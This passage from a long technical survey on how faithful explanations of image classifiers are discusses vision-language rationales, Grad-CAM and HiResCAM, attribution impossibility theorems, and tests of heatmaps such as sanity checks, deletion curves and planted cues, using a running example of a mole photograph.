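*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models tend to give their reasons before the answer. Earlier research on visual explanations mostly put the answer first. Liang and colleagues compared the two orders on several kinds of questions about images and found that only larger models reliably supported the reasons-first order. Putting the answer first caused fewer formatting errors when the output had to follow a fixed structure, which may appeal to developers whose apps display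 the label and the explanation separately.

Many current assistants produce a long working text before they reply, and users may see only a summary of it or nothing at all. The model may settle on its answer in that text, so the reasons in its reply can come after that decision even when they appear above the answer. If the woman first asks whether the mole is a melanoma and then asks why, the new explanation also comes after the answer.

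Reasons can also misdescribe the image, whether they are generated before or after the answer. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) considers people who cannot check the image, such as blind users of an assistant, and proposes scoring explanations for "visual fidelity", or how accurately they reflect the image. A high score would be good evidence that the border is irregular, but not that the border determined the answer.

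### A separate language model given the photograph and the label

In their dermatology experiment, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4V that the image "is diagnosed as" melanoma or nevus and asked it to "Explain to a lay person the reason for this diagnosis". They did not give it the classifier's feature maps, gradients, class scores or confidence figure.

The resulting text cannot contain anything about how the classifier works beyond the label it gave. In symbols,

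p(text | photograph, label, classifier) = p(text | photograph, label)

so once the photograph and the label are fixed, exchanging the classifier for another makes no difference to the text. GPT-4V would get the same prompt whether ink or the border had tipped the label, whether the confidence was 51 or 99 per cent, and even if the researchers had tossed a coin and it had come up "melanoma".

The text may still name the right feature. Irregular borders are common in melanomas, so a classifier may well have learned to use them, and a language model trained on text about melanoma will often mention them. But the text is a guess about what a good classifier would use. The guess is most likely to be wrong when the classifier has relied on a spurious cue, and that is when users most need an accurate explanation.

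Much of the paragraph's structure came from the prompt. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4V to follow the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (change over time), and to skip any item without visual evidence. Asymmetry, border and colour were therefore the researchers' criteria, though a reader could easily mistake them for the classifier's. The prompt for the separate study of doctors addressed a medical reader and did not mention the rule.

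The prompt also limited GPT-4V's answer to reasons, which left it little room to flag a wrong label. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. They report that the text rarely included invented clinical signs but often cited criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. Three dermatologists rated how accurate each explanation was for the skin image, but this did not test whether the explanation was faithful to the classifier.

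A language model can learn more about a classifier if it has evidence of the classifier's behaviour. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for descriptions that lead an image generator to produce pictures the classifier assigns strongly to one class. It keeps the successful pictures and captions them, and a vision-language model then reports patterns it finds in the captions. If the pictures for "melanoma" kept showing rulers, the report could mention them, because the classifier's own scores had guided the search. But the report would describe the class as a whole, so it would not tell the woman whether a ruler, or anything else, had affected how her photograph was classified.

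### A language model that reads the heatmap

A developer can also give the language model a finished heatmap to put into words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, did this with GPT-5.6 Sol for an experiment on perceived understanding and trust. The model received an image of each visualisation, along with background on the prediction task, the type of classifier, the visualisation method and the accuracy figures. The prompt asked for six parts: what the AI does, what kind of visualisation this is, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and the practical implication.

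One of the images was a heatmap of a printed circuit board with a bright yellow area on the left. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that yellow marked regions with a strong influence on the assessment, and placed the suspected fault near a connector. It added that the map showed where the model had detected an anomaly, "not why it occurred". These statements are closely based on the heatmap. GPT-5.6 Sol then advised the inspector to look for a "missing, incorrect, misaligned, or faulty component". Heatmaps do not contain this list, which probably came from general knowledge of circuit boards. The text ended with accuracy figures from the study that had supplied the image.

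According to Truss and colleagues, such a text is faithful only if the heatmap represents the classifier faithfully and the language model translates the heatmap faithfully. Even a perfect translation keeps the heatmap's errors. In the worked Grad-CAM example above, a language model would correctly report that the heatmap highlights the top half of the picture, but this would mislead the user about the upper right cell, whose gradient was zero. The text also cannot restore information the heatmap has lost, such as how regions combined to produce the score.

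The language model can then add errors of its own. It may misread the colours, or infer a reason from a location, for example by citing "the irregular border" when the heatmap only shows a red patch over the edge of a mole. *VERITAS* (2025), a system that judges whether images are real and explains its verdicts, combines Grad-CAM with a vision-language model, and its developers warn of "fluent but factually unsupported descriptions". They also propose merging the Grad-CAM maps of several classifiers to even out their individual peculiarities. This might produce more sensible maps, but it would make the explanation less faithful, because the user needs to know about the peculiarities of the classifier that made the decision.

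The wording also depends on the developer's choices. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists the choice of language model and the quality of the prompt among the limitations of a similar system. Truss and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the one whose output came closest to explanations written by experts. The standard is again resemblance to human explanations, though these experts were at least explaining the same visualisations.

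### The mole under each method

The table gives an invented rationale for the woman's mole under each method, including one for each order when a model explains itself. It marks a clause "possible" if information about the decision could have reached the writer and "coincidence only" if not.

| Method | Clause | Could it be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained on human sentences | "This is a melanoma | Yes, it repeats the classifier's label |
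| | because it is a dark mole with an uneven border." | Possible: the generator receives the classifier's summary of the image, but not which parts of it counted |
| Self-explaining model, answer first | "Probably a melanoma. | Yes, this is the answer itself |
| | The border is irregular." | Possible, although these words came too late to affect the answer |
| Self-explaining model, reasons first | "The border is irregular, | Possible: the answer may have depended on these words |
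| | so this is probably a melanoma." | The answer is the model's own, but "so" is faithful only if the reasons affected it |
| Separate model given photograph and label | "The app's label is melanoma | Yes, the prompt contained the label |
| | because the two halves do not match." | Coincidence only |
| Model that reads the heatmap | "The upper left edge counted most | Possible, if the heatmap is faithful |
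| | because the border is irregular there." | Coincidence only: the heatmap marks a place, not a property |

Four of the five rationales mention the border, and a lay user could not tell from the wording which of them had any connection to the decision.

If violet ink at the upper left had changed the classifier's label, some methods would also be more likely than others to reveal it. A generator trained on human sentences would probably omit the ink unless the people who wrote those sentences had mentioned it. An assistant explaining its own answer could mention the ink, whether it explains before or after answering. A separate model could see the ink in the photograph, but a prompt that asks for ABCDE criteria directs its description to the mole. A model that reads the heatmap could still describe the edge of the mole instead of the ink on top of it, even if the heatmap had a red patch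 in exactly the right place.

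## Mathematical results on what heatmaps can show

In the worked Grad-CAM example, the upper right cell was as red as the upper left, even though its gradient was zero. Draelos and Carin (2020) proved in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM's averaging step can produce marks like this in a family of classifiers.

### Why averaging can mark places the network did not use

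Their proof concerns networks whose last feature maps feed into a single fully connected layer. For each class, this layer multiplies every cell of every map by its own learned weight and adds up the products:

melanoma score = Σ_k Σ_i,j w_k(i,j) × A_k(i,j) + b

Here w_k(i,j) is the weight for row i and column j of map k, and b is a constant. Raising a cell's value by some amount changes the score by that amount times the cell's weight, so the score's gradient with respect to that cell is the weight. Multiplying each cell by its gradient therefore gives exactly the products that the network added up.

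In the example, this cell-by-cell multiplication gives [[8,0],[0,−4]], so the score is 8 − 4 = 4 if b is zero. The upper right cell contributes nothing because the network multiplies the 4 there in the first map by zero, as it would any other number.

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single weight, so the map's contribution to the heatmap has the same pattern as the map itself, scaled and possibly with its signs reversed. Suppose a skin classifier uses uneven pigment in the middle of the picture, where the mole usually is, and gives zero weight to the margins. Grad-CAM could still mark a freckle near the margin, because the feature map for pigment is active there too.

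The proof shows that such errors can occur, but not how large they are in practice. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with the exact products in two trained networks and found a difference for all 20 kinds of object they tested.

### HiResCAM and the networks its guarantee covers

Draelos and Carin's repair, HiResCAM, is the cell-by-cell multiplication itself:

H_c(i,j) = Σ_k ∂y_c/∂A_k(i,j) × A_k(i,j)

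Software usually then applies the same ReLU and rescaling as for Grad-CAM, so the −4 in the example still disappears from the final heatmap. Before these steps, the map is an exact breakdown of the score by location if the network ends in one fully connected layer and the developer uses the last convolutional layer.

This problem does not occur in the networks CAM requires. They average each feature map before the fully connected layer, a step called global average pooling, so every cell in a map has the same gradient. Suppose a second network produces the same two feature maps, averages them to 2 and 0.5, and gives these averages the weights 2 and −2. The score is 2 × 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. Every gradient is 0.5 in the first map and −0.5 in the second. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give [[2,2],[0,−1]], which adds up to 3 and correctly shows that the upper right cell contributed as much as the upper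 left.

The two networks have the same Grad-CAM heatmap after the ReLU step, [[2,2],[0,0]]. Its value for the upper right cell is correct for the second network but wrong for the first. A developer can find out which case applies by looking at the network's final layers, but the woman with the phone can't, because she has only the picture.

| How the network ends | Grad-CAM before ReLU | HiResCAM before ReLU |
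|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one fully connected layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Exact | Exact, and the same map |
| One fully connected layer without pooling | Can mark unused places | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG-16) | No guarantee | No guarantee |

When several layers follow the feature maps, a cell's gradient no longer equals its contribution to the score. In the earlier example of a classifier that computes a × b, both cells hold 1 and both gradients are 1. HiResCAM credits each cell with 1, for a total of 2, but the score is only 1. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes a version of CAM that applies Integrated Gradients to the feature maps instead of the pixels, usually with zero as the baseline. This credits each cell with 0.5, which adds up to the score, but it requires many more gradient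 calculations. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a guarantee like theirs for every architecture. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network whose final layers meet the conditions of their proof.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives another argument for HiResCAM and partly defends Grad-CAM. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint payoff by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. Cai treats the cells as players and the class score as the payoff. If the score is linear in the cells' activations, a cell adds the same amount whenever it joins. That amount is its gradient times its activation, which is the HiResCAM value. Grad-CAM's values generally don't match the Shapley values, but Cai argues that Grad-CAM preserves more of the feature maps, which may be more dependable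 than gradients that are noisy or close to zero. That may be a reason to prefer its maps in some networks, but it doesn't make the upper right cell in the first network any more relevant.

People may also prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps, each pair for the same image and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, they judged the Grad-CAM map more focused 80 per cent of the time and the HiResCAM map 13 per cent of the time. Draelos and Carin warn against treating such focus as a sign of correctness. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate heatmap should highlight the water.

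### A network that cannot use part of the picture

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built networks that cannot use the lower part of a picture, so any positive heatmap value there is an error.

Their theorem is about a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block of cells, and one fully connected layer. They set the weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero and drew all the other weights at random, as developers do before training. They then proved a lower limit on the average Grad-CAM value at any location, taken over all these random draws:

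average value ≥ (V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/16π) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖

V is the number of filters, which must be greater than 20. The feature maps are h by w cells before pooling and h′ by w′ after, and τ is the spread of the random weights. The last term, ‖m‖, measures the brightness of the image patch that the cell is computed from. All the other terms are positive, so the average is above zero wherever the patch isn't completely black, even in the half that the network cannot use.

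The reason is again that Grad-CAM gives each map only one weight. It computes this weight as an average that includes the upper half, where the network's own weights are not zero, and applies it to the lower half as well. Since the network's weights are random, a cell's total is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU removes the negative totals, so the average over untrained networks is positive. The theorem is about this average, and at any one lower cell, about half of these networks would show nothing.

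Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that an untrained network with one fully connected layer is a limited case. They note that a single such layer has been the usual design since ResNet, but this is weaker support than it seems, because ResNet averages each feature map before that layer. All the cells of a map therefore share one weight, and the lower half can't be set to zero separately.

To see whether the effect survives training, they modified VGG-16 and trained it on ImageNet. They permanently set to zero every weight from the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps. The remaining five rows draw on a much larger part of the photograph than the blocks they colour, but no information from the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, a "dead zone" covering 24 per cent of the picture, can reach the score. The network still put the right label first for 66.5 per cent of test images, compared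 with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the zeroed weights.

The researchers then made 200 test pictures with one animal above and another of the same kind in the dead zone. Half were composites of two photographs, and an image generator produced the others from prompts for one animal stacked on another. They scored each heatmap from 0 to 100 by comparing its strength in the dead zone with its strength overall, each measured as the square root of the summed squares. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 for the composites and 21.6 for the generated pictures. A heatmap with the same colour everywhere would score 49, so Grad-CAM highlighted the usable part of the picture more strongly. Six other methods in the same family also marked the dead zone, and EigenCAM scored above 50.

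These scores show that a trained, reasonably accurate network can have this problem. They don't estimate how often ordinary heatmaps go wrong, because the researchers deliberately placed an animal where the network couldn't use it. If the woman photographed her mole above a ruler and the classifier couldn't use the bottom of the picture, Grad-CAM might still highlight the ruler. Someone who knew about spurious cues would then wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on it.

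HiResCAM scored zero because the gradients of the disconnected cells are zero. However, it left 61 per cent of the picture blank. The network couldn't use 24 per cent of the picture, but pixels in the other 37 per cent could still affect the score through the upper cells. HiResCAM's guarantee, where it applies, covers cells in the last convolutional layer, not the picture's pixels, so a blank area on the phone doesn't mean that the skin there was irrelevant.

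### When one attribution fits many models

HiResCAM fixes a flaw in one formula. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a broader result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to every method that scores each input feature by its share in the output and has two properties that researchers often regard as strengths.

- Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image or a set of other examples.
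- Linearity applies when a model simply adds up separate functions of its features. The attribution of each feature must then be what it would be if that feature's function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties under mild conditions. So does SHAP, a popular method that computes Shapley values for the input features.

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a user can tell from an attribution how the model would respond to nearby changes in a feature, for instance whether a darker patch would raise or lower the melanoma score. They proved that no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing. The rule's worst success rate among models whose score would rise and its worst success rate among models whose score would fall add up to at most 100 per cent. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 50 per cent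 for each group, as does always answering "rise", with 100 and 0.

A small example shows why. Three invented models score a photograph by one feature, the darkness of a patch on a scale from 0 to 10. The patch's darkness is 6, and the baseline is 0. In model A, the score equals the darkness. In model B, the score rises by two points per unit of darkness up to 4, then falls by one point per unit. In model C, it rises by two points per unit up to 3, then stays flat.

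| Darkness | Score in A | Score in B | Score in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 (the photograph) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The attribution must be 6 − 0 = 6 for all three models because of completeness. Someone who concludes from this large positive number that a darker patch would raise the score is right about A but wrong about B and C. If the models also added points for the border, the attribution of darkness would still be 6, by linearity. Conversely, if model A gave a score of 3 to every darkness below 3, the attribution would fall from 6 to 3, even though its scores near the photograph would be unchanged.

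The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near the input and any attribution, then adjust the model farther from the input until the method produces that attribution. This requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input, and a family of possible models rich enough to contain the adjusted versions. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. The theorem doesn't apply if the user already knows that the model is a plain weighted sum.

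The plain gradient does distinguish the three models, since it is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. But a user cannot tell from it that B's score peaks at a darkness of 4.

The theorem's main limit is that it describes the worst case, which training may seldom produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages. In one simple family of random curves, the sign of the attribution contradicted the slope at least a quarter of the time. In their tests on trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were mostly close to random guessing. The image tests were about single pixels, and no method, including the plain gradient, did much better than guessing. Questions about a whole region, which matter more to someone looking at a heatmap, might be easier.

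### Whether the theorem applies to Grad-CAM

The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM. Fanale (2026) states in *GRALIS* that Grad-CAM lacks completeness and that its ReLU step destroys linearity. The two small networks show both failures. In the second, the raw map [[2,2],[0,−1]] adds up to the score of 3, but ReLU raises the total to 4. In the first, the score is a sum of separate contributions from the cells, so linearity would require a zero in the upper right, but Grad-CAM gives that cell 2 because of its neighbour's weight.

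Rescaling the map for display causes further failures. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) shows that even plain CAM violates completeness after software normalises the map, if completeness requires the map's total to match the class probability. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) introduced XGrad-CAM, a variant designed to come closer to meeting such requirements. It scored 23.8 and 22.8 in the masked-network test, slightly worse than ordinary Grad-CAM.

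Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem, but a user still can't tell from its heatmap alone how the score will respond to a nearby change. The two small networks have the same heatmap, yet raising the upper right cell of the first map increases the score only in the second network.

HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't contradict the theorem either. It covers only the final step from feature maps to score, which is a weighted sum in the networks concerned, and not how the network turns pixels into feature maps. The version of CAM based on Integrated Gradients probably falls under the theorem when several layers follow the feature maps, because it is complete and those layers can form a rich family of functions.

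### Extensions and replies

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) object to the requirements behind such methods. They show that requiring completeness, linearity and no credit for features that never affect the output largely determines the attributions. For a nearly linear model, any such method gives roughly the gradient times the input. They therefore keep only linearity and build attributions up from very simple functions.

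This removes one of the theorem's assumptions but doesn't show that the user can answer their question from the new attributions. In the introductory version of the method, a feature's attribution is the model's output averaged over all values of the other features. No other feature affects the output of the three darkness models, so the attribution is again 6 for each model.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues extend the negative result. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could label other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because the slope at one point does not limit how the function behaves elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative for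 sufficiently simple models, such as shallow trees or functions with limited slopes and curvature. A developer could thus make an explanation more useful by also reporting how sharply the model's output can change. The proofs are for tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave the consequences for images to future work.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable across models and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking includes every feature, not that the attributions add up to the score. Suppose irregular borders and uneven colour nearly always occur together. Two equally accurate classifiers could then rely on different features, so a faithful ranking would have to change from one classifier to the other. The woman might see a new main reason after an app update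 even though the labels were no better or worse.

### Choosing the question first and querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the user's question precisely and then test the model on it directly. To find out whether a feature matters near a given input, they run the model on random nearby values of that feature. They conclude that the feature matters only if some output changes by more than a chosen threshold, so the test never gives a false positive.

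The chance of missing a real effect depends on how steeply the output can change. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 5 per cent in one pixel can shift the output by 1 per cent. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five queries would detect such an effect with about 92 per cent probability. They estimate that detecting an effect of ten pixels together, such as a small watermark, with more than 90 per cent probability would take about 20,000 queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Developers often don't know how steeply a trained network's output can change.

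A narrower question can take much less computation to answer. If the woman wants to know whether the violet ink changed the label, the app needs only one more run, on a photograph without the ink. A study of 130 skin lesions, photographed with and without surgical marks, used this kind of comparison and needed no heatmap. The answer holds only for that change to that photograph, and someone has to suspect the ink before they can test it.

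## Tests of heatmaps against the model's behaviour

Photographing the mole again without the ink answers only one question about one picture. To test whether a heatmap method is faithful more generally, researchers run it on many images and compare its maps with something they can control or measure. They scramble the network, cover parts of the picture, plant a cue in the training data, or ask experts to outline what the network should have found. These tests are all indirect, because nobody has a correct heatmap to compare with. The same map can do well on one test and badly on another, and Eshghi and colleagues call evaluation a persistent source of disagreement among researchers working on this family of methods.

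### Scrambling what the network learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a heatmap explains a trained network, it should at least change when the training is erased. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the layers nearest the class scores down to those nearest the image. After each step, they drew new heatmaps for the same photographs.

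Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when no learned weights were left. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird was still recognisable several steps later. A viewer who saw only the strength of the values, without their sign, could easily have mistaken the randomised network's map for the trained network's.

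In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised the labels of more than 95 per cent of the images. Such a network does no better than chance on new images because it has learned no connection between pictures and labels. Grad-CAM passed again because its maps became more disconnected, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence.

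The methods that failed behave much like an edge detector, which is standard software that traces sharp transitions in a picture and needs no training. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a network of one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter positions around it are active. In a uniform area, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes where the picture changes, so edges show up even if the filter is random.

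If a method fails this test, that is strong evidence against using it to find out what a model learned. This matters particularly for Guided Grad-CAM, which produced the pictures that Selvaraju and colleagues used in their studies with people.

Passing shows much less. It shows only that the map depends on the weights, and it could depend on them in the wrong way. For instance, Grad-CAM's averaging error comes from the network's gradients, so it would change along with the weights and the map would still pass. A program that added up all the weights and used the total to pick a random spot to colour would also pass. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to rule methods out, not as "a verdict on existing methods".

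Grad-CAM also passed less clearly than the summary suggests. One of the researchers' several measures of how much a map had changed was structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may simply be because Grad-CAM's maps consist of smooth, coarse patches, which resemble each other.

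The outcome also depends on the training task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of an untrained network. When a picture contains only one object, an edge drawing and a faithful map may both mark it, which makes them hard to tell apart.

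Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, applied the test on a larger scale, scoring Grad-CAM on 90 saved states of convolutional networks with three versions of weight randomisation. Nearly all the similarity scores were at or near zero. Lower scores are better on this test, but the researchers attributed these to a known weakness of the scores with gradient-based methods and concluded that such scores don't suit Grad-CAM.

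### Covering and revealing the marked regions

Deletion and insertion tests check whether the marked regions matter to the output. For deletion, software covers the picture bit by bit, starting with the part the heatmap ranks highest, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the ranking is good, confidence falls early. For insertion, the software starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked parts first, and confidence should rise early. The usual summary is the area under the confidence curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

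Suppose a picture has four regions, and the classifier's confidence in melanoma is 0.1 when all of them are covered. Uncovering the upper left adds 0.5, the upper right 0.2, the lower left 0.1 and the lower right nothing. Map A ranks the regions in that order, and map B ranks them in reverse.

| Regions covered | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
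| Order of map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

The area is the mean of the averages of the four pairs of neighbouring values. For map A, it is (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.30. Random orders would average 0.50. The insertion scores are reversed, with 0.70 for map A and 0.30 for map B.

Grad-CAM can do very well on these tests. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports results for 200 images of hand signs. Deletion in Grad-CAM's order gave an area of 0.081, against 0.211 for a random order, and insertion gave 0.888 against 0.605. A variant called Grad-CAM++ drew neater maps that followed the fingers closely, while Grad-CAM's spread over the whole hand and somewhat beyond. Grad-CAM++ scored worse than Grad-CAM on both tests, with 0.110 for deletion and 0.774 for insertion.

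A good score means that the heatmaps ranked influential regions near the top on average over the test images, though the map for any single image could still be poor. The score depends only on this ranking. A good map can also get a bad score. If a photograph contained two rulers and either was enough to produce "melanoma", covering the first would leave the confidence unchanged, even if the heatmap had correctly marked both.

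### What to put in the gap

The main objection to these tests is that covered pictures are unlike any the network was trained on. If a black square covers part of a photograph of skin, the network may react to the square itself, so its confidence may change for reasons unrelated to the region underneath. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes another variant of class activation mapping, reports deletion and insertion scores but treats them as imperfect for this reason.

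In the four-region example, suppose any black square lowers the confidence to 0.1. The values are then 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 whichever region is covered first, so the area is 0.20 for every map. Map B would look as faithful as map A, and more faithful than map A did in the fair test.

Poolpol and colleagues found a similar result in a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They repeated the deletion test, in which lower scores are better, with different ways of removing patches. One of these, attention masking, is available only in transformers. It leaves the patch out of the attention calculation, so nothing has to replace it.

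| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely distinguishable from a random order. With attention masking it was far better than random. The heatmaps were the same in both cases, so a developer who had run only the black version might have discarded a method that works reasonably well on this network. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice. (Their classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, but they point out that a heatmap should be faithful to a weak model as well.)

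The leading method also depended on how the results were scored. Over the full deletion curve, Grad-CAM tied with Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention and gradients across layers. Grad-CAM fell slightly behind when only the first 30 per cent of patches deleted were counted. HiResCAM, whose proof doesn't cover transformers, trailed both methods whatever replaced the deleted patches.

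Retraining also addresses the objection. Poolpol and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels from the images and trained a new network on the altered images, so that its training data included the gaps. In this test, several heatmap methods did about as well as random rankings. However, the retrained network isn't the one whose heatmap the user saw.

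Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, show that the replacement can reverse a ranking. Their networks classify maps of silicon wafers by the pattern of faults. Each point on a map is a working chip, a faulty chip or empty background. They used Grad-CAM on two convolutional networks and on Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid. For ViT-Tiny, an ordinary vision transformer, they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention values through all the layers.

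When the researchers replaced deleted points with zeros, ViT-Tiny had the lowest, and therefore best, deletion area at 0.221, while the three Grad-CAM networks scored between 0.440 and 0.544. When they blurred the points instead, ViT-Tiny rose to 0.693, and a version of ResNet18, one of the convolutional networks, did best at 0.559. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring spreads surrounding faults into the gap, so a small cluster partly survives and a heatmap that pinpoints it gets little credit. They prefer zero for wafers because it is the value of empty background. Photographs of skin have no equivalent value.

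Jia and colleagues also had a more direct reason to distrust Grad-CAM, because the correlation between its heatmaps and the actual faults was close to zero on both networks. On ResNet18, it put nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the faults looked like. On DenseNet121, which was equally accurate, the blob usually sat in one of the lower corners. The wafer's own pattern showed through the colours in the overlays, which made the heatmaps look more responsive than they were.

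RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the model's confidence, did find the influential points, lowering the deletion area to between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks. The test somewhat favours RISE, since both work by covering parts of the image. Even so, RISE did badly on the team's second dataset, photographs of manufactured goods, where it scored 0.886 on the ResNet18 network and Grad-CAM scored 0.413. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a combination of network, heatmap method and replacement, not to a method alone.

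### Planted cues

Researchers can know what a network relies on if they add the cue to its training images themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto the training images of prepubescent children. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

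They counted a network as dependent on the cue only if adding the cue to other images switched the label to the matching class more than 85 per cent of the time. For the comparison networks, the figure had to be below 10 per cent. The study tested four heatmap methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the image. It did not include Grad-CAM, so the results apply to Grad-CAM only by analogy.

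Heatmaps are easiest to check when the user already suspects the tag and looks at a picture that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical and anything above 0.75 counts as high. For bone age, networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so their maps did point to it, but networks that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same pictures. For dog breeds, the difference almost vanished. With plain gradients, the network that ignored the tag even scored higher (0.76) than the one that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network used it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

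A user who suspects nothing and has only ordinary pictures is a harder and more realistic case. If a skin classifier has learned to rely on rulers and the woman's photograph contains none, the heatmap has no ruler to mark. The researchers compared maps from dependent and normal networks on X-rays without the tag and concluded that nothing in them would alert a user. The maps for bone age did differ, since three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But someone with a single network has no normal one to compare it with, and an unusual map wouldn't show them what caused it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective for finding unsuspected cues, and proposes a score for comparing very different kinds of explanation.

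Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, but this was not a lay group, since about half had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, another saw only the labels, a third saw the most influential training images, and a fourth saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a named concept, such as stripes, affects a class. Half the participants knew there might be a spurious cue.

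Among people who weren't warned about possible cues, the median rating for the defective classifier was 4 with labels alone and 3 with heatmaps. For the sound classifier it was 4 in both cases. The heatmaps seem to have made people a little more cautious about the defective classifier, but a 3 is neutral, not a rejection. With a warning, the heatmap group's median was still 3. Only the warned people who saw TCAV scores rejected the defective classifier, with a median of 2, and TCAV works only if somebody has already named the concept to test.

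To confirm that a network relies on a visible cue, a developer should choose pictures that contain the cue and draw heatmaps for the class that the cue favours. A user who sees one heatmap for one photograph cannot deliberately make either choice.

### Agreement with expert outlines

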